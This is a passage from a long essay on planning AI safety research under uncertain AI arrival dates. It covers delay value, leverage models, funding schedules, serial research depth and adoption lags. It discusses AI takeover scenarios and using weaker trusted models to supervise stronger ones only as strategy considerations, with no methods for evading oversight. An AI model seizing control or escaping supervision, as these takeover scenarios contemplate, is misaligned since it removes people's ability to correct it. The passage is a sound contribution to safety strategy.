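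### What one more year is worth

If governments or companies delayed the deadline by one year in every scenario, a project with a lag of *L* would have the survival probability that a project one year shorter has now. Its expected value would rise by

*V* × [S(*L* − 1) − S(*L*)]

The difference in brackets is the chance that, without the extra year, the deadline would have fallen in the project's final year. A project doesn't benefit from the extra year if it would have finished anyway or would still be unfinished at the end of it.

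The table gives rough gains in percentage points of *V*, using the average yearly chance of arrival around each lag.

| Payoff lag | Gain from one extra year (Ord) | Gain from one extra year (Kokotajlo, March) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about 3 points | about 10 points |
| 5 years | about 5 points | about 10 points |
| 12 years | about 4 points | 1 to 2 points |
| 50 years | about 0.5 points | under 0.5 points |

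Gaining a year is worth most to projects that would finish around the time AI is most likely to arrive. With the invented payoffs used earlier, the twelve-year project gains most on Ord's forecast, about 11 units, while the theory gains about 3 despite its much larger payoff. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the five-year project gains most, about 13 units, and the theory gains at most about 2.

Longer delays make much more difference to medium-length research. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants to spread development over many years, "maybe a decade or so". A ten-year delay would raise a twelve-year project's chance of finishing in time from 50% to more than 90% on Ord's forecast, and from 22% to about 80% on Kokotajlo's. The fifty-year theory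 would gain only about five percentage points on Ord's forecast, so someone who wants to finish it in time needs a very long pause or a much faster way of doing the research.

One commenter on Ord's essay thinks the field puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into gaining time, because alignment research is less likely to succeed the sooner AI arrives. For the researcher's own project, delaying AI by a year is worth exactly as much as finishing a year sooner. She has some control over when she finishes but very little over when AI arrives. But a delay would also help everyone else's projects. If a thousand comparable projects are under way, a one-in-a-thousand chance of delaying AI by a year is worth as much as cutting a year from her own project.

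## Should research aimed at early arrival get extra weight?

A piece of safety work may do more good on some timelines than on others. Its leverage on a timeline is the good it would do, on average, if that timeline turned out to be true, regardless of how likely the timeline is. If a year of the researcher's work would do five times as much good with AI arriving in 2030 as in 2045, she should prepare for 2030 even if she thinks 2045 is three times as likely.

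### Work that gains from waiting and work that doesn't

In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asked when different kinds of work do the most good. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People can't see a distant threat clearly, so they may prepare for it badly. Suppose someone spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might later learn that another risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that working on regulation would have been a better use of her time. Nobody could blame her for not knowing, but she would have relied on luck more than necessary. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

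Other kinds of work gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means checking whether a field is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if it isn't. The sooner people correct a mistake, the less effort they waste on it. Another is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better. Starting early leaves more years to use the improvement.

The last is growth, or using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected this kind of growth to slow once the most interested people had joined, and warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

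He concluded that people should put more into these activities over the following decade and leave more of the specific research for later. Money, political influence and committed people are useful whatever the final problem is, so nearsightedness hardly affects them. He guessed that growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much if done early. If both of his guesses are relative to later research, an hour of growth work in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of specific research.

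That advice depended on having 25 to 35 years, and twelve have passed. Anyone who expects AI in 2028 should think the period for specific research has already begun. It's also doubtful that the field followed the advice. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again twelve years later, one commenter thought that people and resources had been drained from efforts that were growing well, and that this had happened several times.

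### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to do more specific research early. Many people will have the chance to work on a danger forty years away, but only those working now can do anything about one four years away. If extra work brings diminishing returns, an hour of work now should count for more against the early danger than against the later one.

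He expected diminishing returns because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose a solution is equally likely to need 1–10 researcher-years, 10–100, 100–1,000 or 1,000–10,000. Raising the total effort from 10 researcher-years to 100 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 also adds 25 points, but takes 900 researcher-years instead of 90. In general, the chance of success rises linearly with the logarithm of total effort, so one extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total effort people will have put in by the time they need the solution.

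Cotton-Barratt compared an early case, in which roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years, with a late case, in which it arrived 20 to 70 years away. For each case, *p* is its probability and *n* is how relevant present work would be to it, which allows for nearsightedness. An extra unit of work on either case is worth *p* × *n* ÷ *r*, so

value(early) ÷ value(late) = [*p*(early) ÷ *p*(late)] × [*n*(early) ÷ *n*(late)] × [*r*(late) ÷ *r*(early)]

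The last ratio is inverted because more total effort makes each extra unit less valuable. He left out a ratio for uncertainty about each problem's difficulty because he thought it would not be large.

This direct-work model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that effort on each case grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. If someone raises the total effort to date by 1%, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. Because success depends on the logarithm of effort, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes. The total future effort no longer matters. What matters is *h*, the work already done, because one extra unit is a larger percentage of a small total:

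value(early) ÷ value(late) = [*p*(early) ÷ *p*(late)] × [*h*(late) ÷ *h*(early)]

To fill in the numbers, he asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, for their guesses.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
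| Work already done, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so an extra hour on the early case was worth about three times as much as an hour on the late one, even though the colleagues thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the late case was worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in different directions and expected the true value to be somewhere between their results.

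Neither result is precise enough to settle much. Only the probabilities were estimated after a discussion, and the other rows each rest on five people's guesses. Multiplying the guesses in the direct-work model gives 0.12 using the lowest and 153 using the highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the answer. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought that work on the late case was useful mainly for the people and attention it attracted, and should be designed with that in mind.

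He did see a weak case for doing more research aimed at early arrival, partly because he suspected people were avoiding it. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will probably look foolish afterwards. Fear of looking foolish is a much weaker deterrent in 2026, when many people in the field expect AI within a few years.

### The direct-work model with 2026 values

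The direct-work model can be updated by comparing arrival within five years (the early case) with arrival in 5 to 50 years (the late case). Ord's March forecast puts the early case at 20% and the late case at about 55%, using the interpolated figure for year 50, which is a ratio of 0.36. The other inputs are assumptions. Relevance stays at the 2015 median of 1.5. If work on AI safety grows by 20% a year, and AI arrives in year 3 in a typical early case and year 12 in a typical late one, the nine extra years of growth make total effort about five times as large in the late case (1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2). Multiplying 0.36 × 1.5 × 5 gives a factor of about 2.7 in favour of early arrival.

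The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. Growth of 10% lowers the answer to about 1.3, and 25% raises it to about 4. Replacing Ord's probabilities with Kokotajlo's from March, and changing nothing else, gives at least 8. That is too high, because AI would also tend to come sooner in Kokotajlo's late cases than in Ord's, leaving the field less time to grow.

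The model also leaves out the time research takes to produce results. On Ord's forecast, half of the early probability falls within the first three years, so a three-year project aimed at early arrival would finish too late for that half, and the answer drops from 2.7 to about 1.4. But a twelve-year project aimed at late arrival can help with only about 25 of the late case's 55 percentage points, which brings the answer back up to 3. The researcher's fifty-year theory would be too late even for the late case, though partial results along the way might help.

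Cotton-Barratt warned that his result depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success rose with the square root of effort instead, a tenfold difference in total effort would change the value of extra work only about threefold, and his 2015 medians would give 1.0 instead of 3.3. The logarithmic rule must also fail when the available effort is far too small. If alignment needs a theory that nobody could produce in three years, extra work on a three-year deadline adds almost nothing, however neglected that work is.

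The early case also becomes less neglected as more people work on it. If they doubled the total effort aimed at it, the extra value of each further hour would fall by half. Ord suspects that people already working on AI's dangers hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He wants the rest of the world to hedge more. In his interview with Wiblin, he said governments should do this while also building institutions, treaties and technical approaches that may take many years.

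Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord that most people should focus on early arrival. He gives it a high probability, with about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years. He also thinks early arrival offers more leverage, partly because it is neglected and partly because it is easier to aim at a world that has changed little. He considers early arrival more dangerous, and thinks most safety work does more good in dangerous worlds. Finally, he expects people to think more practically about events that are close.

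Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. This is plausible for the researcher's two projects. The methods behind her deception test could outlast the models she built it for, whereas a theory that is only a third finished might be useless in 2029. But early work can also go out of date quickly, as the decline in monitoring with Astra showed.

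A related argument for starting with early arrival is that if AI arrives late, there will still be time to prepare for that. Forethought replies that some of that preparation would achieve less if delayed. Ord's growth work is a good example, because an organisation that starts recruiting in 2036 can't make up the ten years of growth it missed. Greenblatt, despite his short timelines, has also argued that people concerned with the long-term future spend too little on building their community.

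### Forethought's three scenarios

The research organisation Forethought examined leverage in the rough note it published in January 2026. It compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- **The end of 2027.** A leading American company very probably gets there first, and better software then drives very fast progress. Governments have adopted little AI and signed no binding agreements about it. The safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but has no time to spend most of the money well.
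- **The end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, though China has a substantial chance, and today's top companies may have lost their places. Institutions have had nearly a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower.
- **The end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had twenty more years to understand the problem. Progress after automation is probably slower still, so people may be able to put a lot of human-level AI labour to work on safety before anything much more capable exists.

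Some plans suit one arrival date better than another. Outreach to high-school students is worth much less if AI arrives in 2027. Building a safety community in China takes a long time and matters more if China might lead. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if there is no time to invent new ones.

To compare the dates more generally, Forethought separates two ways of improving the future:

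takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes power, and preventing a dictatorship achieves nothing if AI has already taken over. People working on one risk may not control the other. Arguments about leverage usually consider only how much the work reduces takeover risk. Forethought asked whether the amount achieved by preventing a takeover also changes with the arrival date.

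The note's two estimators, Mia and Will, assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They split the chance of reaching such a future into four steps, estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones and no takeover, and multiplied the probabilities. Each cell lists Mia's estimate, then Will's.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
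| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
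| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

On these estimates, a future without takeover is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Forethought also finds it worth 55–90% more in 2035 than in 2045, though the upper figure comes from an arithmetic error. The note gives Mia's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.16. With the correct products, the range is about 60–75%.

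A researcher trying to prevent takeover should therefore aim at 2027 over 2035 only if she could reduce the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 scenario. If she could cut it by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. This comparison doesn't include the probability of each scenario, so she has to multiply each reduction by that probability separately.

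Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly meet this condition. If AI arrives soon, there is no time to train many others, so their skills are scarce. Funders have more leverage if AI arrives later, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when nobody has time to start organisations or train staff, and a slower transition might let funders pay for a great deal of AI labour. Forethought therefore recommends that funders concentrate on dates closer to 2035. Overall, it thinks efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work at the shorter end of that range and funding at the longer end.

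The conclusion is different for people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups. Their work matters only if people avoid an AI takeover, and Forethought thinks avoiding one is more likely if AI comes later, because the safety field would have more money and knowledge, and slower progress would give people time to use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. But later AI could also be riskier in one respect, since current models learn from human writing and understand human values fairly well, while a later design might start from something more like strategy games. Forethought can't tell whether the scope for improving the future grows or shrinks with time, since its community would know more but would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI. It tentatively suggests aiming this work at arrival dates such as 2045.

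Both of the researcher's projects aim to prevent takeover, so the advice to aim early applies to her. But the note appeared almost two years before the end of 2027. In December 2026, that date is only about a year away, too soon for her two-year test. If she follows the general advice about dates 2 to 10 years away, she should plan for the end of 2028 or soon after, as long as a company is ready to adopt the test when she finishes.

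### What the 30–50% depends on

Most of the advantage for 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. If the dates differed only in the first two rows, Mia's advantage for 2035 would be 4% and Will's 6%. Mia calls her numbers for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and Will says he is particularly unsure about reflection. Their figures for values are also far apart, with Mia giving 57% for 2027 and Will 16%. This gap doesn't remove the advantage for 2035, which depends only on how each person's figures change between the two dates.

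The first row is easier to check because Mia explains her reasoning. For 2027, she puts the chance that the United States gains overwhelming power over every other country at 85%, and the chance that a small group then takes control at 22%. For China, her figures are 10% and 50%. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045, she lowers the chance of American dominance to 35% and the risk of a small group then taking control to 7%, but raises the chance of Chinese dominance to 50%.

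If she had given China the same risk as the United States at each date, the row would read 79%, 92% and 94%, and later arrival would look better throughout. The row is therefore worse in 2045 than in 2035 because of her judgement about China. That judgement is a forecast about Chinese politics two decades ahead, a subject on which alignment researchers have no special knowledge.

Forethought acknowledges that the numbers are fragile. The estimators initially thought a later transition would produce a better future, and changed their minds mainly because of China. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They care more about the point that the calculation should include the value of survival.

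Even taken at face value, an advantage of 30–50% is small compared with the uncertainty about how much risk someone could reduce at each date. In the direct-work model, changing the field's growth rate from 10% to 25% a year changed the answer by a factor of three. The different advice for researchers and funders rests mainly on the claim that skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI arrives soon, not on the table. The specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey who saw funding as the main bottleneck would probably disagree with that claim. If they are right, a funder might do a lot of good quickly by paying for people who are already trained.

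### Weighting each date by what one can change

All of these arguments are attempts to apply the rule that a researcher should weight each possible arrival date by its probability multiplied by the difference they can make if AI arrives then. A researcher who follows this rule can give 2029 more weight than its probability alone would justify without believing that AI will arrive that year.

The level of danger affects how much difference she can make. Suppose alignment succeeds with probability *s*, and her work raises the odds of success by a fixed proportion. The chance of success then rises by an amount roughly proportional to *s* × (1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. Her work therefore makes little difference when success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless.

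Greenblatt's claim that dangerous worlds offer more leverage is therefore right only up to a point. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% with early arrival and 5% with late arrival, this factor favours early arrival by more than three to one. If the chance with early arrival is 95%, the advantage disappears, because the factor is the same at 5% and 95%. People who think early arrival would very probably lead to catastrophe can have good reason to prepare for later dates, even if they think early arrival is likely.

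Some of them go further and plan only for worlds where alignment succeeds, because they think nothing they do matters in the others. This gives early and late arrival the wrong weights. Suppose the two are equally likely, and alignment succeeds 20% of the time if AI arrives early and 80% of the time if it arrives late. Out of 100 worlds, 10 early ones and 40 late ones end in success, so a researcher who looks only at successes gives late arrival 80% of the weight. But if her work raises the odds of success by a tenth, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success in either case, so she should weight the two equally. Looking only at successes misleads her because most of the late ones would have happened without her, and it leaves out some early failures she could have prevented.

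Planning for success can also lead people to count on time that nobody has obtained yet. Suppose AI would arrive in 2030, but a treaty could delay it until 2040, and alignment usually succeeds only with the treaty. A researcher who considers only the worlds where alignment succeeds would usually see a 2040 deadline, so a ten-year project would seem safe. But those worlds have the extra ten years because someone negotiated the treaty before 2030. If she has good evidence that others will get it signed, she should move her whole forecast later, including for worlds where alignment fails.

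The rule has different implications for different people. Someone with a senior job at an AI company can do a great deal if AI arrives in 2028, while a seventeen-year-old can do almost nothing by then but might do a lot by 2040. They should plan for different dates even if they agree on how likely each date is. Estimating how much difference one can make is the hard part, and it is easy to adjust the estimate until it supports the project one already prefers.

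### How fast to spend money

For a funder, preparing for early arrival largely means spending sooner. Michael Dickens built a toy model in which donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest. In the model, everyone dies if donors haven't funded enough research by the time artificial general intelligence arrives; otherwise, any remaining money still has value.

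In Dickens's model, if the median arrival date is 2050, annual spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of the money. If the median is ten years away, spending starts at 5% a year and drops to 1–2% if AI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, donors spend nothing for the first fifty years. Shorter timelines therefore call for faster spending, but never for spending everything at once. Dickens notes that the model unrealistically lets money turn into research instantly.

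In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In the model, donors buy both research and influence over AI developers, and both can lose value over time. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little when people are far from ready, a lot in the middle, and little again once success is nearly certain.

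The best average spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was usually between 5% and 35% a year, while Cook and Corlouer thought donors were spending at most 3%. The best rate was highest when the median arrival date was 2030 and safety was hard. When safety was equally hard but the median was 2050, it fell below 10%.

They also tested whether donors who expect AI soon should nevertheless save in case it comes late, and found that in most cases they should not. The main exception is when success is unlikely at present but becomes much more likely after a level of preparation that donors could reach within a few decades. Saving then gives them a chance to reach that level. Conversely, donors who expect AI late should sometimes spend as though it were early, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades or becomes expensive quickly.

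These results depend heavily on the inputs. The model has around 40 adjustable numbers, some of which Cook chose after only about five minutes' thought. It assumes that spending cannot delay AI, and it deals poorly with research funded by others. Its estimate of the available money was also out of date almost at once, because more than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. In their model, donors with much less money should spend a smaller share of it each year, because they need to save to reach the steep part of the curve.

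A researcher can't save her working years for later, but she can use them to recruit and train others. When a reader asked Dickens about this, he adapted his model to labour, assuming that the field had 1% of the capacity it needed, that recruiting and training brought a 20% return, and that the median arrival date was 2050. In this model, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled it correctly. The plan takes Ord's preference for growth to an extreme, and the field would have done no safety research of its own in the half of cases where AI arrives before 2050.

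## How long does foundational research take, and can more people shorten it?

Dickens's plan for labour, in which the field does nothing but recruit and train people until 2050, assumes that a large workforce could then quickly do work that would take a small one longer. That is true of some research. If the researcher wants to run her deception test on a hundred models, a hundred assistants can take one each. But if she has to prove the first theorem of her theory before she can state the second, the assistants can't work on both at once.

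Serial depth is the number of research steps that must be done one after another. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord suggested that deep, novel research might be like building a skyscraper, where builders can't start a storey until the structure below is complete. If people left all of this research until late, many researchers would have to work on it at once, and each would add less.

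Ord was least certain about this part of his essay. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. He couldn't say how far ahead the research had to begin, or whether a head start was worth the risk of working on the wrong problem. Serial work would be a reason to start a theory decades early if it took twenty years, but not if it took two.

### A fifty-year programme

Suppose a research programme contains *s* years of serial work and *p* years of work that people can divide among themselves. With *n* researchers,

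time to finish = *s* + *p* ÷ *n*

Computer scientists use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much extra processors will speed up a program. If the theory of goal-directed systems would take one person 50 years, and 20 of those years are work that must be done in sequence, the formula gives 20 + 30 ÷ *n* years for *n* people. The chances below use the same interpolated forecasts as before.

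| Researchers | Years to finish | Chance of being in time (Ord) | Chance of being in time (Kokotajlo, March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25% | at most 10% |
| 5 | 26 | 39% | about 10% |
| 50 | 20.6 | 43% | about 13% |

The first four recruits save six years each, but the next 45 save only about six weeks each, and no number of recruits gets the total below 20 years. If the field spent ten years recruiting before anyone began the serial steps, even an unlimited workforce would finish 30 years from now at the earliest.

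The formula leaves out the time people spend coordinating. Ord refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on managing software projects, known for the claim that adding people to a late project makes it later. Suppose each member of a team takes up 2% of every other member's time. In a team of five, each person loses 8% of their time, which hardly matters. In a team of fifty, each loses 98%, so the whole team works no faster than one person would alone. Organisations avoid this by splitting into small groups, but then somebody has to fit the results together.

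In other ways the formula is too pessimistic. It assumes that nobody can start the shared work until the serial steps are finished. If both could go on at once, three people could finish in 20 years, with one doing the serial steps and two dividing the rest.

Several people can also attempt the same step independently. Suppose the 20 serial years consist of four steps, each equally likely to take 2 years or 8. One person needs 5 years per step on average. If five people try each step and it is done when the first of them finishes, the average falls to about 2.2 years per step, or just under 9 years for all four. This works only if the attempts are independent. If a step is slow because everyone learned the same wrong concepts, all five attempts will take 8 years.

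### Soares's argument about serial time

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that alignment lacks serial time more than anything else. He was responding to people who defend their work on making AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more.

In his example, aligning an AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, for instance by 180 people over five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AI is 26 years away, there is time for everything. Suppose someone's research supplies all 900 years of the parallel work but brings AI forward by two years. AI then arrives in 24 years, a year before the four long pieces can be finished, and alignment fails.

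Soares anticipates the objection that far more researchers will join once AI is close, because the danger will be obvious, funding will be available, and there will be a misaligned system to study. He doubts that things would go so well. Even if they did, he says, the extra researchers would help only with work that can be divided among them, because they don't add calendar years.

He thinks observing how current systems behave can mostly be done in parallel, while finding the right concepts is mostly serial work. His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to withdraw and think for years. He believes technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas. The next generation learns enough from those ideas to understand the problem, and is young enough to replace them. If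 alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, and he considers even 25 years fast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compared safety research with capabilities research in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), which asks whether a richer world would be more dangerous. He expected safe AI to depend on mathematics and insight, while developers could assemble unsafe AI from many pieces and rely more on raw computing power, so extra people and money would speed up unsafe AI more. In the discussion he put the odds that safe AI involves such insight-heavy problems at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The success of ever larger language models since 2013 fits his description of how people would build AI, but it isn't evidence about what AI safety requires.

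Soares concludes that most research that advances both alignment and capabilities does more harm than good. He is more favourable to theoretical work similar to agent foundations, even where it might speed up AI. He would like a larger network of people to pursue this work, provided they are careful about what they publish. However, he guesses that it won't succeed, and he doesn't want everyone to switch to it.

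He also admits that we would have decades left only if timelines were longer than his own median, but says he expects more time in the worlds where things go well. As with the imagined treaty, those worlds may have more time because somebody obtained it. So his argument gives more reason to avoid using up time than to expect anyone to finish the theory.

### How much does a lost year cost?

One commenter wanted Soares to put numbers on this. Nearly everything people do affects when AI arrives, and the commenter thought other effects, such as those on AI builders' attitudes, were often much larger. The commenter estimated that each doubling of the interval between knowing roughly how advanced AI will work and having strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future, and that research that keeps actual systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen that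 interval. Another reader expected people to build superintelligence before they understood roughly how it would work, which would make the interval negative, and the two did not agree on whether doubling it would be good.

Soares's example is stark partly because it assumes a fixed date for AI's arrival. If the date is uncertain, losing two years removes only part of a 25-year programme's chance of finishing in time. On Ord's forecast, that chance is about 39.4%, and it would fall to about 38.0% if AI came two years sooner in every scenario, a loss of roughly 4% of the programme's value. Trading two years for all 900 years of shared work, as in the example, would then be worthwhile unless the shared work was already at least 96% likely to be done by the time the serial work was.

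Soares could answer that it is that likely, since he expects serial work to be the bottleneck. So a lot depends on how much of the shared work would get done anyway, which he doesn't estimate. Real projects also have far smaller effects on both AI timelines and alignment work. One paper might bring AI forward by a day and supply a few researcher-years of alignment work.

Another commenter on Soares's post thought this way of reasoning was too fuzzy to trust, because most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet. People can therefore reach whichever conclusion they like, and they will tend to find that their own work is good on balance. That warning applies to both engineers at AI companies and theorists, including Soares when he makes an exception for work like MIRI's.

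### Is alignment really so serial?

Some readers doubted that serial time was the bottleneck. One pointed out that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once someone invents a framework, many engineers could build on it in parallel.

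The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a similar pattern in technology generally. He says a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to demonstrate solidly in a laboratory, and some take much longer because of false starts or one very hard step. After that, many people rush to work on the idea, and major improvements follow every six months or so. This is one experienced person's impression, but it would explain why a field can look very slow for years and then suddenly absorb hundreds of people.

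Others objected that researchers can't tell in advance which work is serial. Choosing the right long problem may depend on results from many short ones, so starting early on the problem that looks most serial could waste the head start.

Some serial steps may also require better AI. A commenter noted that people can mostly interpret what the filters in a deep image network detect, but not the filters in a shallow network trained to read handwritten digits. If that pattern holds more widely, researchers who study the insides of networks may have to wait for more capable models before taking their next step. Faster AI progress would then bring forward some of the serial work as well as the deadline. It would help the researcher's theory only if the theory depended on such findings.

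One reader of Yudkowsky's post said that institutions such as peer review already let mathematicians share work that looks serial, and that people have explored new areas of mathematics quickly as a result. Another compared AI safety with the semiconductor industry, where research has had so much money that any remaining delay probably comes from steps that can't be hurried. Safety research had very little money in 2013, so a shortage of people could have been what slowed it. ARC's thinly staffed line of research may still be slow for that reason. In the fifty-year example, adding a second researcher saves 15 years.

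Making researchers more productive can shorten serial work even when adding researchers can't. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that he had the effect of growth backwards. If each person gets more done in a working life, one person can carry out successive steps that would otherwise be split among several people, each starting from ignorance. In the example, making five researchers 25% faster at everything cuts the programme from 26 years to 20.8. Without the speedup, finishing that soon would take about 38 researchers. The reply's own examples are self-driving cars and better coffee lids, which free up time, and it concedes that growth might not speed up thinking itself. AI assistance is the obvious candidate for speeding up thinking.

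### How long does research take to reach users?

Economists have measured how long academic research takes to affect industry, and their figures differ mainly because they use different start and end points. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed 76 large American manufacturing firms about new products and processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms said that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. These took an average of about 7 years to go from the academic finding to first commercial use.

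That figure leaves out a lot of slow research. Mansfield counted only academic work done within 15 years of the product, and if a product depended on several findings, he measured from the last one. An earlier study of innovations from 1953 to 1973 had no 15-year limit and still found an average lag of 7.2 years, so the limit may not have mattered much. Measuring from the last finding probably matters more, because it leaves out most of the time needed to develop a theory built over decades.

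Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, measured the effect of accumulated academic science on productivity in whole manufacturing industries. He found that research affected productivity roughly 20 years after it appeared. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a whole industry takes longer to change than one firm takes to launch a product. An AI safety method might need only a handful of companies to adopt it, so Mansfield's endpoint is closer to the researcher's situation.

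*Research Lags Revisited*, a paper on American agriculture, warns that many researchers underestimate the delay between first funding research and seeing its economic effects. It also says that precise views about the delay are hard to justify, because new ideas build on old ones and farmers adopt innovations at different times and places.

### Learning from human preferences

At least one AI safety method has an easily traced path from publication to wide use. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI on people's judgements. A person watched pairs of short clips of the AI's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the AI's training reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task that is hard to score with a hand-written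 rule.

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models. In January 2022, the company's InstructGPT models, trained partly with this method to follow instructions, became the default for its paying developers. ChatGPT followed that November. The method therefore took about four and a half years to reach its first large commercial use, and about five and a half to reach a product for the general public.

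The method had advantages that a theory of goal-directed systems lacks. It already worked on simple tasks when the paper came out. OpenAI, one of the laboratories that invented it, also built the product, so nobody had to persuade an outside company to use it. The method also made the models more useful to customers, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to adopt it. A theory that explained when an AI would accept correction might not give a company that incentive.

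The lag depends on the starting point here too. The formula that turned people's choices into scores came from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and the lag is 70 years if counted from then. But nobody spent those decades working towards chatbots, and the method also depended on language models becoming good enough to be worth training with it.

### What a lag can say about unfinished theory

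A long lag between two results doesn't prove that the work had to be done in sequence. If a field took 20 years to get from one to the other, the steps between them needed at most 20 years, and perhaps far fewer, because people may have neglected the problem or lacked money. For the same reason, the 66 years between Good's recognition of logical uncertainty and the logical induction criterion are weak evidence that the work needed many sequential steps. Slow progress despite plenty of capable people and money would be stronger evidence. None of these lag estimates separates out such cases, so Soares's 25 years remains a guess.

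All these lags also come from research that somebody eventually used. Mansfield began with products and looked back to the findings behind them, so he would not have come across a theory that no product used. If two theories in ten reach users after 7 years and the other eight never do, a study like his would find a lag of 7 years, although a new theory has only a 20% chance of being used. The researcher has to estimate her chance of success separately.

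The figures are more informative about the end of her programme. After academics have the last result they need, firms have typically taken several more years to turn it into a product. If this step takes up 7 of the theory's 20 serial years, more theorists can shorten only the other 13. A company might adopt the result faster if it was frightened enough or already had engineers working with the theorists. A theorist who expects to finish close to the deadline therefore has reason to involve a company's engineers years before proving the last theorem.

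## Could AI systems finish the slow research?

Extra theorists can't shorten research steps that have to follow one another, but faster thinking can. If AI systems could do in a week what takes a mathematician a year, the researcher might not need to finish her theory of goal-directed systems, only to develop it far enough for AI to continue.

### An unfinished theory as a set of instructions

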